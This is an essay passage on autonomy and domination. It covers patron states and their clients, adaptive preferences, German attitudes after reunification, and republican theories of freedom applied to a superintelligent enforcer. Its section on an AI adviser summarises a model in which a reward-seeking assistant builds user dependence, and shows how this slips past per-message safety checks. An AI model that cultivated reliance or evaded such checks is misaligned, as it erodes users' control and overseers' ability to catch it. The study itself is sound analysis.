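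Abkhazia, Transnistria and Northern Cyprus scored within five points of one another, too small a difference to be meaningful, but their relations with their patrons differ greatly. Abkhazians pushed to remove "integration" from a treaty, while in a 2006 referendum 97 per cent of Transnistrian voters supported independence followed by free association with Russia. Northern Cyprus, which only Turkey recognises, has had freer politics than Turkey for years. In October 2025 its voters replaced Ersin Tatar, the president Turkey favoured, with Tufan Erhürman, who wanted to reunite the island as a federation.

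*Does recognition matter?* compares seven de facto states at the end of 2020, measuring only how far patrons had placed their own people in each client's government and armed forces.

| Client and patron | Patron's people in the government | Patron's troops |
|---|---|---|
| Abkhazia (Russia) | More than before recognition in 2008 | About 4,000 |
| South Ossetia (Russia) | 4 | About 4,000 |
| Transnistria (Russia) | 1 | About 1,500 |
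| Northern Cyprus (Turkey) | 2 of 23, both of whom came as children | About 40,000 |
| Nagorno-Karabakh (Armenia) | 2 of 10 | Withdrawing after a lost war |
| Donetsk (Russia) | 4 of 20, and 2 others born in Russia | Unclear |
| Luhansk (Russia) | 6 of 19, and 1 other born in Russia | Unclear |

The study tested whether clients have more freedom once their patrons recognise them as states, and found no clear pattern. Its figures also show that the number of foreign officials is a poor measure of a patron's control. Russian citizens led the first separatist government in Donetsk, in eastern Ukraine, but some of them proved unruly. Moscow supported replacing them with more compliant locals, which reduced the number of Russians but increased Russian control. It also relied on "curators" such as Kiriyenko, who supervise a client from Moscow and hold no office in its government. Curators are harder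 to detect than the Japanese officials in Manchukuo's ministries were.

A foreigner in high office may have little power. Vadim Brovtsev, a Russian with no previous connection to South Ossetia, became its prime minister in 2009. Local media accused his team of embezzlement, and Putin had to order the territory's president to stop the harassment.

The study adapts an index that Sandra Kamilova and Eiki Berg built in 2011 to distinguish a de facto state from a puppet state, using Transnistria as their case. They looked at the client's economic dependence, the patron's influence on the client's institutions, the population's loyalty to the patron, and the patron's own interests. They judged institutional influence by how many officials came from elsewhere, how democratic the territory was, how many of the patron's troops it hosted, and how much the patron influenced decisions.

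*Does recognition matter?* leaves out influence over decisions, because it is a possible result of placing officials and troops in a territory. This is a sensible correction, since an index that counts officials, troops and subsidies together with control itself assumes that these means of control work. Loyalty is also ambiguous, because a population that admires its patron may have little reason to defy it, but that does not make its government a puppet. To find out whether a patron's means of control work, an observer has to look at what happens when patron and client disagree.

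### How much a successful act of defiance proves

A patron may tolerate a client's defiance because it hardly cares about the issue. Russia failed for many years to get a law opening Abkhazia's housing market to Russians, but this would mean little if Russian leaders were only mildly annoyed. The Pitsunda dispute supports this suspicion. Abkhazia was about as dependent on Russia in that case, but Putin personally wanted the estate, and Abkhazia gave way. Its success on housing therefore did not show that it could refuse Russia on everything.

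The best guide to how much a patron cares about an issue is what it does to get its way. Abkhazia's rejection of the investment agreement in 2024 is therefore much better evidence of real autonomy than its rejection of the housing plan in 2010, because Russia had already stopped the salary supplements when parliament voted on the agreement.

A patron's public statements are a poorer guide. In May 2014 Putin asked the separatists in Donetsk and Luhansk to postpone their referendums on independence, and they went ahead. This apparent defiance is weak evidence of autonomy, because Russia was involved in the conflict from the start and Putin may have made the request for foreign governments to hear. A patron that wanted its client to look independent could easily stage such disagreements.

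It also matters whether the defiance lasts. Voters in South Ossetia rejected Moscow's preferred candidate for president in 2011, but the territory's supreme court annulled the election. Transnistria's voters also rejected Moscow's candidate that year, and the winner took office. Sometimes the punishment comes much later. The Serb separatists who ran part of Croatia in the early 1990s repeatedly ignored instructions from their patron, President Slobodan Milošević of Serbia. When Croatia attacked in 1995, Milošević did not rescue them, and their state collapsed within days.

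It also matters who defies the patron. In 2024 Abkhazia's president sided with Russia, while members of parliament and a crowd resisted. The episode showed that Abkhazian society could block a policy, but not that the government was free to choose one. Abkhazia's residents also don't share equally in its autonomy. The constitution reserves the presidency for ethnic Abkhazians, who also dominate parliament. Villages with many ethnic Armenians voted heavily for Gunba, the candidate the opposition regarded as Moscow's.

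Domestic pressure is probably the main reason Abkhazia had so much room to resist Russia. Crowds had driven out three presidents in a row by 2024, so a president who gave Russia too much risked losing office. Chania pointed out that presidents could use this in negotiations by telling Moscow that the opposition would crush them if they gave in.

Russia's concern for its reputation also protected Abkhazia. Russia had recognised it as a state and could not easily abandon it without looking unreliable to its other allies. The Russian politician Konstantin Zatulin said that withdrawing recognition would mean a complete loss of face. Russia could still cut particular payments, as it did in 2024, but a threat to abandon Abkhazia entirely was not very believable.

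Caspersen and Gueudet found that clients could gain more freedom to act even after a serious breach with their patrons. They studied the Bosnian Serbs after Serbia negotiated a peace agreement in 1995 against their leaders' wishes, and Nagorno-Karabakh after its defeat in 2020. Neither could break with its patron, but they courted other supporters, obstructed the patron's plans or appealed to sympathisers inside the patron state. Both ended up with a less unequal relationship, though this did not prevent Azerbaijan from conquering Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023.

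Abkhazia may also have benefited from Russia's limited attention, since it is small and Russia had other concerns. Russia's ambassador said in 2018 that the officials who controlled the money were still trying to solve problems "in a friendly manner", but that they might make demands one day. By 2024 they were making demands. Russia had long had most of the means it used that year, but it had become more willing to use them, and this was the main change.

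The absence of defiance is very weak evidence about whether a client state is autonomous. South Ossetia has accepted much closer integration with Russia than Abkhazia has, but many South Ossetians want to join Russia because most Ossetians already live there. They have sometimes disagreed with Moscow because they wanted more integration than it did. In 2017 they elected the candidate who pressed hardest for union, although Russia preferred someone else and did not want to annex the territory at the time. An observer who looked only for resistance to Russian influence would have missed this disagreement.

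The test also gives no result for most of the ten communities. The six that choose D in cases 2, 3 and 4 do nothing the enforcer is known to dislike, whether they are frightened, content or under its influence. In case 1, three communities choose G, the policy closest to the one the enforcer bars. If the enforcer is known to dislike G as well and leaves them alone, they pass.

Kolstø suggests that Russia might not need to repeat its 2024 punishments of Abkhazia, because Abkhazians now know that it is willing to use them. If that is right, the two governments will clash less often in the coming years. That would leave less evidence for testing Abkhazia's autonomy, and anyone who counts clashes could wrongly conclude that the governments have learned to get along.

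## When the authority shapes what people want

Two governments may also stop clashing because the weaker one has come to want what the stronger one wants, as six of the ten communities did in case 4. Six communities in case 3 also choose policy D, but they like it for reasons of their own. Removing the enforcer would not distinguish the two cases, so an observer has to find out where the preference for D came from.

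### Power over wishes

The social theorist Steven Lukes argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that getting people to want something is a form of power over them. Lukes's encyclopedia entry on power (2012) presents this view alongside two older ones.

On the first view, power is visible when people openly disagree and one side wins. Robert Dahl applied this idea to New Haven by checking whether a supposed ruling elite regularly got its way on important issues, and concluded that no such elite existed. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that powerful people can also control the agenda, so some grievances never get a hearing. But their view gives an observer no way to tell whether a consensus is genuine when nobody has a grievance.

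The powerful can prevent conflict by influencing what other people notice, believe and want, which Lukes calls the *third dimension of power*. They can do this without intending to, and without either side being aware of it.

Lukes's most disputed claim is that this kind of power can lead people to act against their own interests. An observer could show this only by knowing what is good for people independently of what they want, and a paternalistic enforcer could claim the same knowledge. Judging whether people are autonomous doesn't require that knowledge. Even if policy D were excellent for all six communities in case 4, their ability to form their own goals would still be impaired.

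The anthropologist James Scott doubted that authorities often shape what people want. He studied slaves, serfs, prisoners and other subordinate people, and argued that most of them only pretend to consent while secretly resisting. If he is right, many apparent examples of case 4 are really case 2, because people's preferences are hidden rather than altered.

### The fox and the grapes

In La Fontaine's fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes on a high trellis, cannot reach them, and declares that they are too green to eat. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the fox to introduce *adaptive preferences*, which people form by adjusting their wishes to what they can get. Elster was criticising the idea that a society is just if it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing when he is kept from the grapes, because he thinks they are sour, even though he thinks so only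 because he can't have them.

An enforcer could change people's wishes without teaching or censoring anything, just as nobody manipulated the fox. Barring H might be enough to make people stop wanting it. Fear could also make people stop wanting policies the rules allow. If parents in the frightened communities of case 2 stop mentioning E, F and G, and their children grow up thinking these policies foolish, case 2 will turn into case 4 without the enforcer doing anything more.

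Some adjustments to circumstances seem harmless, as when a runner with a bad knee deliberately learns to enjoy swimming. Elster calls this *character planning* and considers it compatible with autonomy. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, objects that Elster never says what autonomy is. Elster treats autonomy as whatever remains after we set aside desires formed in faulty ways, but we need some idea of autonomy to know which ways are faulty.

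### Ordinary upbringing

The main objection to treating case 4 as a loss of autonomy is that every preference has causes outside the person. The communities in case 3 also came to like D through outside influences, such as their parents, teachers or climate. If an outside cause were enough to stop a preference from being a person's own, nobody would have preferences of their own. An observer therefore needs a way to distinguish corrupting influence from ordinary upbringing.

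Colburn examines several ways to make sense of Elster's distinction. One is that corrupted preferences form unconsciously, but so do most others, including the desires for food and sleep.

Perhaps desires that an authority has shaped fail to be autonomous because they conflict with the person's deeper values. On the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's theory, people are autonomous if they can reflect on their desires and accept or change them in light of higher-order preferences (preferences about what to want). Marilyn Friedman's counterexample is a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband. She does not want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she had no such disobedient desires. Dworkin's theory gives priority to her wish to be obedient, although that wish is more obviously a product of her oppressive upbringing.

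Colburn answers that adaptive preferences result from *covert influence*, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains them. The fox could hardly go on believing the grapes are sour if he realised that he believes it only because they are out of reach. The runner, by contrast, knows why she took up swimming.

This account of the fox is plausible, but it covers only some of the ways an enforcer could shape people's wishes. Suppose the enforcer openly writes every schoolbook and praises D in all of them. Everybody knows where their opinions came from, so the influence isn't covert, but pupils who have never read a good argument for E have had little chance to form their own view.

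### Christman's historical test

The philosopher John Christman proposed, in effect, asking people whether they accept how they came to want something. In *Autonomous by default*, Quante (2012) regards this attention to a person's history as a crucial advance on theories like Dworkin's. Christman's first condition for being autonomous with respect to a desire, which Mele (2020) quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*, is that the person did not resist the desire's development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention. Christman also requires that nothing inhibited the person's ability to reflect, and that their reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception.

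Researchers could apply this test to the ten communities by telling each one how its preference for D arose. One community might learn that its members' grandparents chose D after a long public debate, and see nothing wrong with that. Another might learn that the enforcer had removed every favourable account of E from its libraries. If its members are outraged and start to reconsider D, their preference fails the test. The test rightly treats the two preferences differently, even though both had outside causes.

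The test works less well if the enforcer also shaped the standards by which people judge their own history. Someone who learned in childhood that the enforcer knows best may be grateful to hear that it chose the library books. Christman's added conditions are meant to exclude such cases. But to apply them, an observer must know how someone would reason without the enforcer's influence, which is as hard to discover as what they would want without it.

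A preference can also fail the test even when people are right to keep it. Christman acknowledged that someone might love being able to play the piano but hate the way they learned. He also acknowledged that irrelevant accidents can affect what a person would have done in a hypothetical situation. In practice, people's reactions may depend on who tells them about their past and how.

Therefore, if most people turn against D when they learn why they want it, that is strong evidence of corrupting influence, whereas their continued approval is only weak evidence that there was none. Their approval is stronger evidence if they have rejected other things the enforcer taught them.

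### East and West Germans after reunification

The best-known evidence on whether rulers can change what a whole population wants comes from Germany. The Allies divided the country in 1945, communists governed the East for four decades, and both parts have had the same political system since October 1990. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) used this history to study whether communism had changed what people expected from the state.

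Their data came from the German Socioeconomic Panel, a survey that returns to the same households each year. In 1997 and 2002, interviewers asked who should be responsible for people's financial security in five situations: unemployment, illness, old age, needing care, and having a family. The possible answers ranged from "only the state" to "only private forces". The researchers had about 11,400 sets of answers from West Germans and 7,000 from East Germans, and compared people of similar age, income, education, occupation and family situation.

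In 1997 East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than West Germans to want the state to take all or most of the responsibility. So four decades under an intrusive state had not turned them against state provision. Part of the difference was economic, because the East was poorer and gained from redistribution. Government transfers to the eastern states accounted for about a quarter of the gap.

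The gap was largest among people who had lived longest under communism. It was 21 to 49 points for those born in 1930 or earlier, and 3 to 11 points for those born after 1975.

By 2002 the overall gap had narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that it would close 20 to 40 years after reunification if it kept narrowing at the same rate. About two-thirds of the change came from people changing their minds, and the rest from younger people replacing older ones.

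But the gap between East and West Germans then narrowed more slowly. In *Good bye Lenin revisited*, Fuchs-Schündeln and Bondar added data from 2017 and found that East Germans still wanted more from the state than West Germans did. The remaining gap on care for the sick was 9.8 points, which would take another 98 years to close at the pace since 2002. Among Germans born in the 1990s, those with an East German parent were more likely to want the state to support families and the old, even though they had never lived under communism. If communist rule created the preference, parents have continued to pass it on since the regime ended.

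### The Germans of 1924

These conclusions depend on the two populations having been alike before the division. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, show that the border followed the boundaries of older states and provinces, and that the counties on either side already differed.

| Average county | Later West Germany | Later East Germany |
|---|---|---|
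| Blue-collar share of the workforce, 1925 | 35.6% | 47.4% |
| Communist vote, December 1924 | 5.0% | 9.9% |
| Vote for all left-wing parties, December 1924 | 25.4% | 40.6% |
| Protestant share of the population, 1925 | 49% | 91% |

Migration probably made the difference larger. About a fifth of the East's population moved west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. In later surveys, these migrants favored a smaller role for the state than other West Germans did.

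Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln had anticipated some of this. They pointed out that average incomes in the two regions were almost the same before the war, and that if migration explained the whole gap, individuals would not have changed their minds after reunification. The second point is a good one, because if people's wishes changed within five years under a new system, they could also have changed during four decades under the old one.

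The pattern by age is less convincing than it looks, because most people old enough to choose to leave before 1961 belonged to the older generations. If those who disliked state control left, the older people who stayed would favour the state more strongly for that reason alone.

Communist rule probably changed what East Germans wanted, but nobody can say exactly by how much, because nobody asked Germans the survey's questions before the division. Researchers have to estimate the starting point from votes and occupations. If the East was already 6 points more favourable to state provision in 1945, and that difference would have lasted without communism, then communism would account for about 10 points of a 16-point gap.

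The study also can't show whether the influence was corrupting. East Germans may have absorbed propaganda, become used to state provision, or learned from experience that some of that provision worked well. West Germans had grown up with different schools, newspapers and politicians. The gap reflects two different upbringings, and neither group shows what Germans would have wanted without any government's influence.

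### An adviser that people stop questioning

East Germany's government controlled the schools, the press and the border. An enforcer might not need to control any of these if people came to it for advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) analyses an AI system that can only talk and that people are always free to ignore.

Oberman gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later can't find the way alone. The driver's goals haven't changed, but the driver has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

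In the model, ε (epsilon) is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. The rest of the time, people do what they would have done anyway. Reliance changes after each message:

new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η (eta) is how strongly the message encourages reliance, and δ (delta) is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.1 and reliance doesn't fade, three such messages raise ε from 0 to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.27.

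To say how much control the person has lost, Oberman needs a measure of power, and sets four requirements for it:

- It must not depend on assumptions about how likely people are to have various goals.
- It must measure the ability to make outcomes different, not the good luck of being in a pleasant situation.
- It must give an adviser no power if its messages have no effect, and the power of someone acting directly if the person always obeys.
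- It must allow a loss to be calculated by comparing what the person could attain at the start with what they attain later.

Oberman defines a person's power as the results they can guarantee whatever the adviser says. Suppose someone left alone would always do a difficult, valuable task, but the adviser could recommend an easy, worthless one. The person can then guarantee only a share 1 − ε of the value, where ε measures their reliance on the adviser. The guarantee falls as reliance grows, even if the adviser always recommends the valuable task. Heitzig and Potham's metric is the closest earlier measure, but they meant it as a goal for AI systems.

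Oberman's main result concerns an adviser that its designers reward for users' approval. A message that builds reliance is slightly less useful, so it costs the adviser some approval now, *c*. But users who rely on the adviser question it less and rate it more highly, by an amount α for each unit of ε. If reliance doesn't fade, and the adviser values each round at γ (gamma) times the previous one, building reliance pays as long as:

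α × η × (1 − ε) × γ / (1 − γ) > *c*

When α is 1 and η and *c* are both 0.1, an adviser should build reliance from zero only if γ is above 0.5. If γ is 0.9, it should keep building reliance until ε reaches about 0.89. The same reward can therefore lead an adviser to give plain answers in a short relationship but build dependence in a long one.

A safety check before release would not prevent this. No single message can shift behaviour by more than the current value of ε, so every message passes even as ε rises. A fixed cap on ε would limit how much of the guarantee people could lose. Erasing the relationship often enough would remove the incentive to build reliance. With η at 0.01 and γ at 0.95, building reliance never benefits the adviser in sessions of 15 rounds, but it does in sessions of 16. Neither safeguard reverses what people have already done on the adviser's recommendation.

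These are proofs about a deliberately simple model, with illustrative numbers. The model assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the person could do alone, that reliance raises approval, and that people either follow advice or disregard it. A real driver might instead infer from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead, and choose a third route. The model also leaves out the loss of skill through disuse, which would make matters worse.

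The most important assumption for case 4 is that the person's wants never change. Oberman leaves Lukes's third dimension to future work, so the model explains how an adviser could gain influence over what people do, but not over what they want. People who no longer question an adviser's directions would probably also be easier to persuade to change their goals. Oberman's measure of loss judges the outcome by the person's original wants, so it would then be useful only to someone who had recorded them.

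### What to record, and when

Such a record would also separate case 3 from case 4. In case 3, six communities preferred D before the enforcer had any influence on them, whereas in case 4 only one did, if the communities started with the same tastes as the original ten. A secret ballot held at that time would reveal the difference. Asking people later is a poor substitute, because they may sincerely believe they have always liked D.

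The ballot would not show that the enforcer caused the change. Five communities might have moved to D because they saw it working well next door. To test whether the enforcer was responsible, researchers need some communities that it does not teach or advise. The enforcer could still bar H everywhere, so these communities would be as safe as the others. If D becomes equally popular among them, the teaching and advice probably did not cause the change. Because H is barred everywhere, this comparison would miss wishes that people gave up only because H was barred, as the fox gave up the grapes.

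If the enforcer did change what people want, the remaining question is whether they would accept how it did so. To judge that, they need an accurate account of what it taught, recommended and removed.

| Evidence | What it helps to establish | When to collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Ballots and surveys of what people want, and why | Whether their wishes changed | Before the influence begins, then regularly |
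| Communities without the enforcer's teaching or advice | Whether the enforcer changed them | Chosen beforehand and followed throughout |
| Copies of what it taught, recommended and removed | How it changed them | As it happens |
| People's reactions to this history | Whether they accept how it happened | Afterwards |
| Their wishes once the influence ends | How long the effect lasts | Afterwards, perhaps for decades |

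Only the last two kinds of evidence can be collected later, and both are hard to interpret without the others. Even a good initial survey becomes less useful with time, because its designers cannot foresee every policy that will matter, and after a few generations nobody who answered it will be alive. Researchers would then depend mainly on the comparison communities, and they could not create new ones once the enforcer was advising everyone.

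## Whether unused power already removes autonomy

A record of what people wanted before an enforcer influenced them can help show whether their wishes are their own. Republican political theorists (named for the Roman republic, not the American party) think that people may be unfree even if they are. In their view, people lose their freedom as soon as somebody has unchecked power over them, even if that person never uses it.

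### Freedom as non-domination

In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), the philosopher Philip Pettit traces this idea to the Roman contrast between slaves and free people. A slave with an indulgent master might do as he pleased every day, but only because the master allowed it.

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit gave three conditions for domination. One party dominates another to the extent that:

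- it is able to interfere with the other;
- it can do so arbitrarily, meaning at its own pleasure, without having to respect the other's interests as the other sees them;
- the interference would affect choices that the other is in a position to make.

Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, deceiving someone about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these.

Pettit gives the example of a horse whose rider leaves the reins loose. The horse goes wherever it likes, but it isn't free, because the rider can pull the reins at any moment, however unlikely the rider is to do so.

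A person can also interfere with someone without dominating them. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) gives the example of a drinker who hands a friend the key to the drinks cabinet and asks the friend to return it only at 24 hours' notice. The friend who makes the drinker wait is interfering, but on the drinker's terms. If the friend instead held on to the key out of concern for the drinker's health, that would be domination. Pettit therefore requires that people control the power others have over them, even when those others mean well.

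Pettit argues that a state can govern its citizens without dominating them. A state could dominate its citizens by refusing to let them leave, by singling out those it disliked, or by imposing whatever laws it wished on everyone. Citizens can prevent this domination if they uphold a constitution, vote, and challenge officials in the courts and on the streets. They will still lose some decisions. But if the state decides to build a prison near their homes, they should have good reason to think the decision was bad luck and would have been made even if no official was hostile to them.

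Since complete protection is impossible, Pettit proposes an "eyeball test". People have enough protection if they can look others in the eye without having good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. The test depends on whether people have good reason for fear or deference, not on how they feel. Timid people may fear someone who has no power over them, and people may be dominated without knowing it. A survey in which nobody reported fear of the enforcer would therefore not show that the respondents were free.

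The four cases of the ten communities look much more alike on this theory. The enforcer has the same power over the communities in every case, so whether they are dominated depends on whether they control the enforcer, not on how many of them choose D.

### Sparrow's argument against a friendly superintelligence

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that computers might one day gain control, and that "if we're lucky" they might keep people as pets. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even this lucky outcome would be a form of slavery. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out the argument as a series of premises, which amount to the following:

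1. People should want to be free.
2. If so, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. Anything that is able to interfere arbitrarily in their choices dominates them, whether or not it ever does so.
4. A friendly superintelligence would be able to interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
5. Therefore, people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise, because a friendly AI might interfere only when this was good for people, and so might seem unable to act arbitrarily. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, and that people are free only if they could resist the interference.

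The AI might also ask people what they wanted and carry out their decisions. But Sparrow argues that listening to citizens is not enough, and that they must also be able to stop their government, in the last resort by overthrowing it. People who worry about superintelligence generally assume it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power, so this check would be missing.

Finally, the AI's designers might guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone. Sparrow admits that this possibility pushes our ideas about liberty and free will to their limits. But as long as the AI could harm people if it wanted to, they would depend on what it wanted. They would be free only if it *could not* act against their interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to.

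Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine with one would count as an agent. Sparrow also thinks a fixed motive would be dangerous, because the machine's idea of human interests might come to differ from people's own. Luck questions the point about agency, since most people cannot form a desire to torture a child for fun and are still agents.

Pettit's theory may leave more room for such a machine than Sparrow allows. According to Simpson, Pettit accepts an internal check on the powerful if it disables them, as a phobia does. An AI that was incapable of wanting to break its rules might pass this test, but a strong and stable preference for keeping them would not be enough.

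Sparrow also expects people to pander to a superintelligence, as dogs and cats work to please their owners. This predicted behaviour is another case of anticipated reaction, but the argument doesn't depend on it, since Sparrow would regard people as unfree even if they never thought about the machine. Sparrow concludes that people have strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence.

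### Luck's comparison with God

Luck tests Sparrow's argument by applying it to God. Luck uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. Such a God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow God or face God as an equal. If Sparrow is right, people should therefore want God not to exist, whether or not they believe in God.

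Anyone who would welcome God's existence must reject one of the premises. Luck finds no relevant difference between God and a friendly superintelligence that would save the fourth premise, and so turns to the first, which is that people should want to be free.

Luck imagines two futures in which humanity uses a friendly superintelligence to transform itself, becomes decadent and fearful, and decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. In one future, the superintelligence cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, it can do so and stops the attack. The superintelligence dominates people only in the second future, but Luck thinks that future is clearly better.

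Luck concludes that people should want *optimal* freedom rather than as much freedom as possible. An agent that optimised their freedom would leave them alone unless interfering was the right thing to do, and would count their loss of freedom as a reason against interfering. It would stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding a child a little too harshly. Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents have to dominate their children to some extent, because removing that power would also remove much of the care and intimacy that children need.

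The parallel with God won't persuade everyone. A committed republican may be content to wish that God did not exist. Swinburne's conception of God also includes goodness, whereas people would have to find out whether a particular machine was good. Luck accepts that this is the real question and is not confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of agent.

The two futures are more persuasive, but they concern whether domination can be justified, not whether it occurs. Luck accepts that the superintelligence in the better future dominates people and makes them less free. An investigator who agreed with Luck would record the same loss of freedom as Sparrow would, but might still approve of the enforcer.

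### Whether only probability matters

Other critics deny that unused power in itself reduces freedom. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer hold that freedom depends on what other people prevent us from doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) describes how this approach explains what is wrong with arbitrary power. People who must grovel to get what they want cannot combine certain actions, such as speaking their minds and keeping their jobs. Arbitrary power also usually makes interference more likely. If interference is very unlikely and nobody has to grovel to avoid it, people lose little freedom.

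Kramer's example is a gentle giant who could overpower everyone nearby but prefers to live alone, foraging and meditating. Kramer argues that the giant dominates the neighbours but doesn't make them any less free.

The disagreement is easier to see if we split the probability of interference into two parts:

chance of interference = chance that the stronger party tries × chance that it succeeds if it tries

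The table applies this to two invented cases.

| | Chance of trying | Chance of success | Chance of interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile neighbour in a well-policed town | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Benevolent enforcer | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% |

If only the overall probability matters, the neighbour is ten times as great a threat to freedom as the enforcer. Republicans reach the opposite conclusion because they look at the chance that interference would succeed if attempted. Lovett and Pettit explain in *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2019) that their theory does use probabilities. They want protection to be as likely as possible to work if the stronger party turns hostile, however unlikely that hostility is.

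Republicans add that unused power can affect how others behave. If a society allows husbands to control their wives, employers may be reluctant to hire any wife, including one whose husband would never interfere. But Carter and Kramer can accept this, because a job that nobody will offer her is an option she has lost.

The republican position is harder to state exactly. If people were free only when interference was impossible, nobody would be free to walk down a street, because a passer-by might stab them. Republicans have replied that freedom requires only that nobody can interfere *with impunity*. That leaves unclear whether prosecuting 70 per cent of stabbings would be enough, or whether victims would be free even if the police caught every attacker.

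For ordinary people whose habits are well known, the overall probability seems the better guide. It is harder to use with a superintelligent enforcer, whose chance of success is close to 100 per cent by definition, because the result then depends almost entirely on an estimate of what the enforcer will want. That is a good reason to worry about the enforcer's power, but Carter and Kramer can accept it too.

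### Whether anyone can escape domination

Simpson argues that freedom as Pettit defines it is impossible. Suppose each of three masters is too weak to control a slave alone, but any two could do so together. All three are kind, so the slave does as he likes. But he could not stop two of them if they changed their minds, so he still has reason to stay on good terms with them. Everyone who lives among other people is in a similar position, because some group could always overpower them.

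Pettit cannot easily deny that unorganised groups have such power, because in his theory citizens keep the state from dominating them by being ready to resist it together. Unless they have this power before they organise, nothing prevents the state from dominating them all, but the same power would let them turn on any one citizen.

Lovett and Pettit reply that people who all want the same thing may still be unable to act together. Suppose two neighbours would each like to attack a woman who jogs past their homes, but could do it only as a pair. They can't yet attack her, because neither knows what the other wants. Both would have to know that they shared the wish, know that the other knew, and have an obvious plan. White customers in a café in the American South in the early twentieth century could meet these conditions. If each knew that the others would help throw out a Black customer,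 they dominated that customer even if they did nothing.

Citizens who are ready to defend their constitution may meet the conditions too. But their shared norms and civic groups prepare them to resist a government, not to persecute a random neighbour, and would probably hinder any attempt to do so. Pettit compares them to drivers, who can avoid collisions together by following the rules of the road but can't use those rules to attack cyclists together.

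The philosopher Niko Kolodny objected that if the people can check the state, they can also harm someone by ceasing to check it. Pettit answers that a shared plan for checking the state does not give people a shared plan for ceasing to check it.

This reply works for the jogger, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it seems ad hoc and that large or well-placed groups would still count as dominating. Sean Ingham and Frank Lovett have since proposed another test, under which we can ignore the possibility that someone is hostile if nobody would act differently after learning for certain that they weren't. In a patriarchal society, employers might hire a woman after learning that her husband is benevolent, so she counts as dominated, whereas the same news would change nothing in San Francisco.

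The example of the ten communities shows a flaw in this test. If the communities learned for certain that the enforcer would act only against H, their choices would change in case 2 but not in case 3. The test therefore suggests that the enforcer dominates the communities in case 2 but not in case 3, although it has the same power over them in both. Critics make a similar point about a husband who could lock his wife in the house, when everyone knows she is too ill and depressed to want to leave.

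A superintelligent enforcer would dominate people however the dispute about coalitions is settled, because it would need no partners and would know its own strength. But if Simpson is right, people without an enforcer are dominated too, so we can't tell whether an enforcer has made people less free just by finding that they are dominated.

Simpson concludes that people can be free even at the mercy of others, provided those others restrain themselves, so freedom depends on civic virtue. If the same holds for machines, a superintelligence with reliable enough values could leave people free. Simpson also suggests in passing that machines might one day protect people without intending to. Such a machine would be more like a lock than a master, but Sparrow's argument concerns machines with wills of their own.

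Kolodny argues instead that slavery is wrong because it makes one person another's inferior. On his account, power makes someone an inferior only if it affects how the two people relate to each other, for example if the weaker one feels afraid, or grateful that the stronger one holds back. Such power is less objectionable if it is brief, limited or easy to escape. Pettit objects that, on this view, a wife whose husband regretted his legal power over her would have little to complain about, even if the law stayed the same.

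Kolodny also holds that only individual human beings can be someone's superior. If so, a superintelligence might be unable to subordinate anyone, though the people who directed it could. But he accepts that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable for other reasons.

### Freedom as independence

List and Valentini (2016), in *Freedom as independence*, defend a position between these two sides. They agree with republicans that freedom requires a *robust* absence of constraints, so it is not enough that others happen to leave us alone. But they reject the republican view that a restriction may leave people just as free if they have the right kind of control over it. They regard this as a moral element in republican freedom, and say that a constraint makes people less free whether or not it is justified.

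If the communities properly controlled the enforcer, Pettit would say that its ban on policy H did not dominate them. But List and Valentini would count the ban as a loss of freedom even if H was torture, though they could add that the loss was worth it. Their approach suits an investigator because people who disagree about H can still agree about what the enforcer prevents. Pettit denies that republican freedom has a moral element, since whether anyone checks a power is a question of fact.

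In *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, Moen argues that freedom as independence is impossible because a theory has to trade the range of people's freedom against its robustness. Protecting people against every change in their neighbours' wishes means restraining the neighbours, and List and Valentini count justified restraints as losses of freedom too. Moen thinks republican freedom may be possible, but that its requirement of protection is too vague for anyone to be sure.

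### Frankfurt's intervener

Power that nobody has used might still affect the autonomy of the communities in case 3, even though they choose D for their own reasons. In 1969, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt published a case about moral responsibility that helps explain how.

In an example from Frankfurt, Black wants Jones to do something but would rather not get involved. He will step in only if he sees that Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt argued that he is as responsible as he would have been without Black, because Black had no influence on his decision. In Frankfurt's view, an inability to do otherwise excuses people only if it is the sole reason they acted as they did.

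Critics ask how Black can know what Jones is about to decide. If the signs Black relies on don't guarantee the decision, Jones can still decide otherwise. If they do, the example assumes that something had already determined the decision, and philosophers dispute whether people are responsible for such decisions. This problem matters less for communities, because an enforcer can wait until a community has voted for a policy and then stop it from carrying the policy out.

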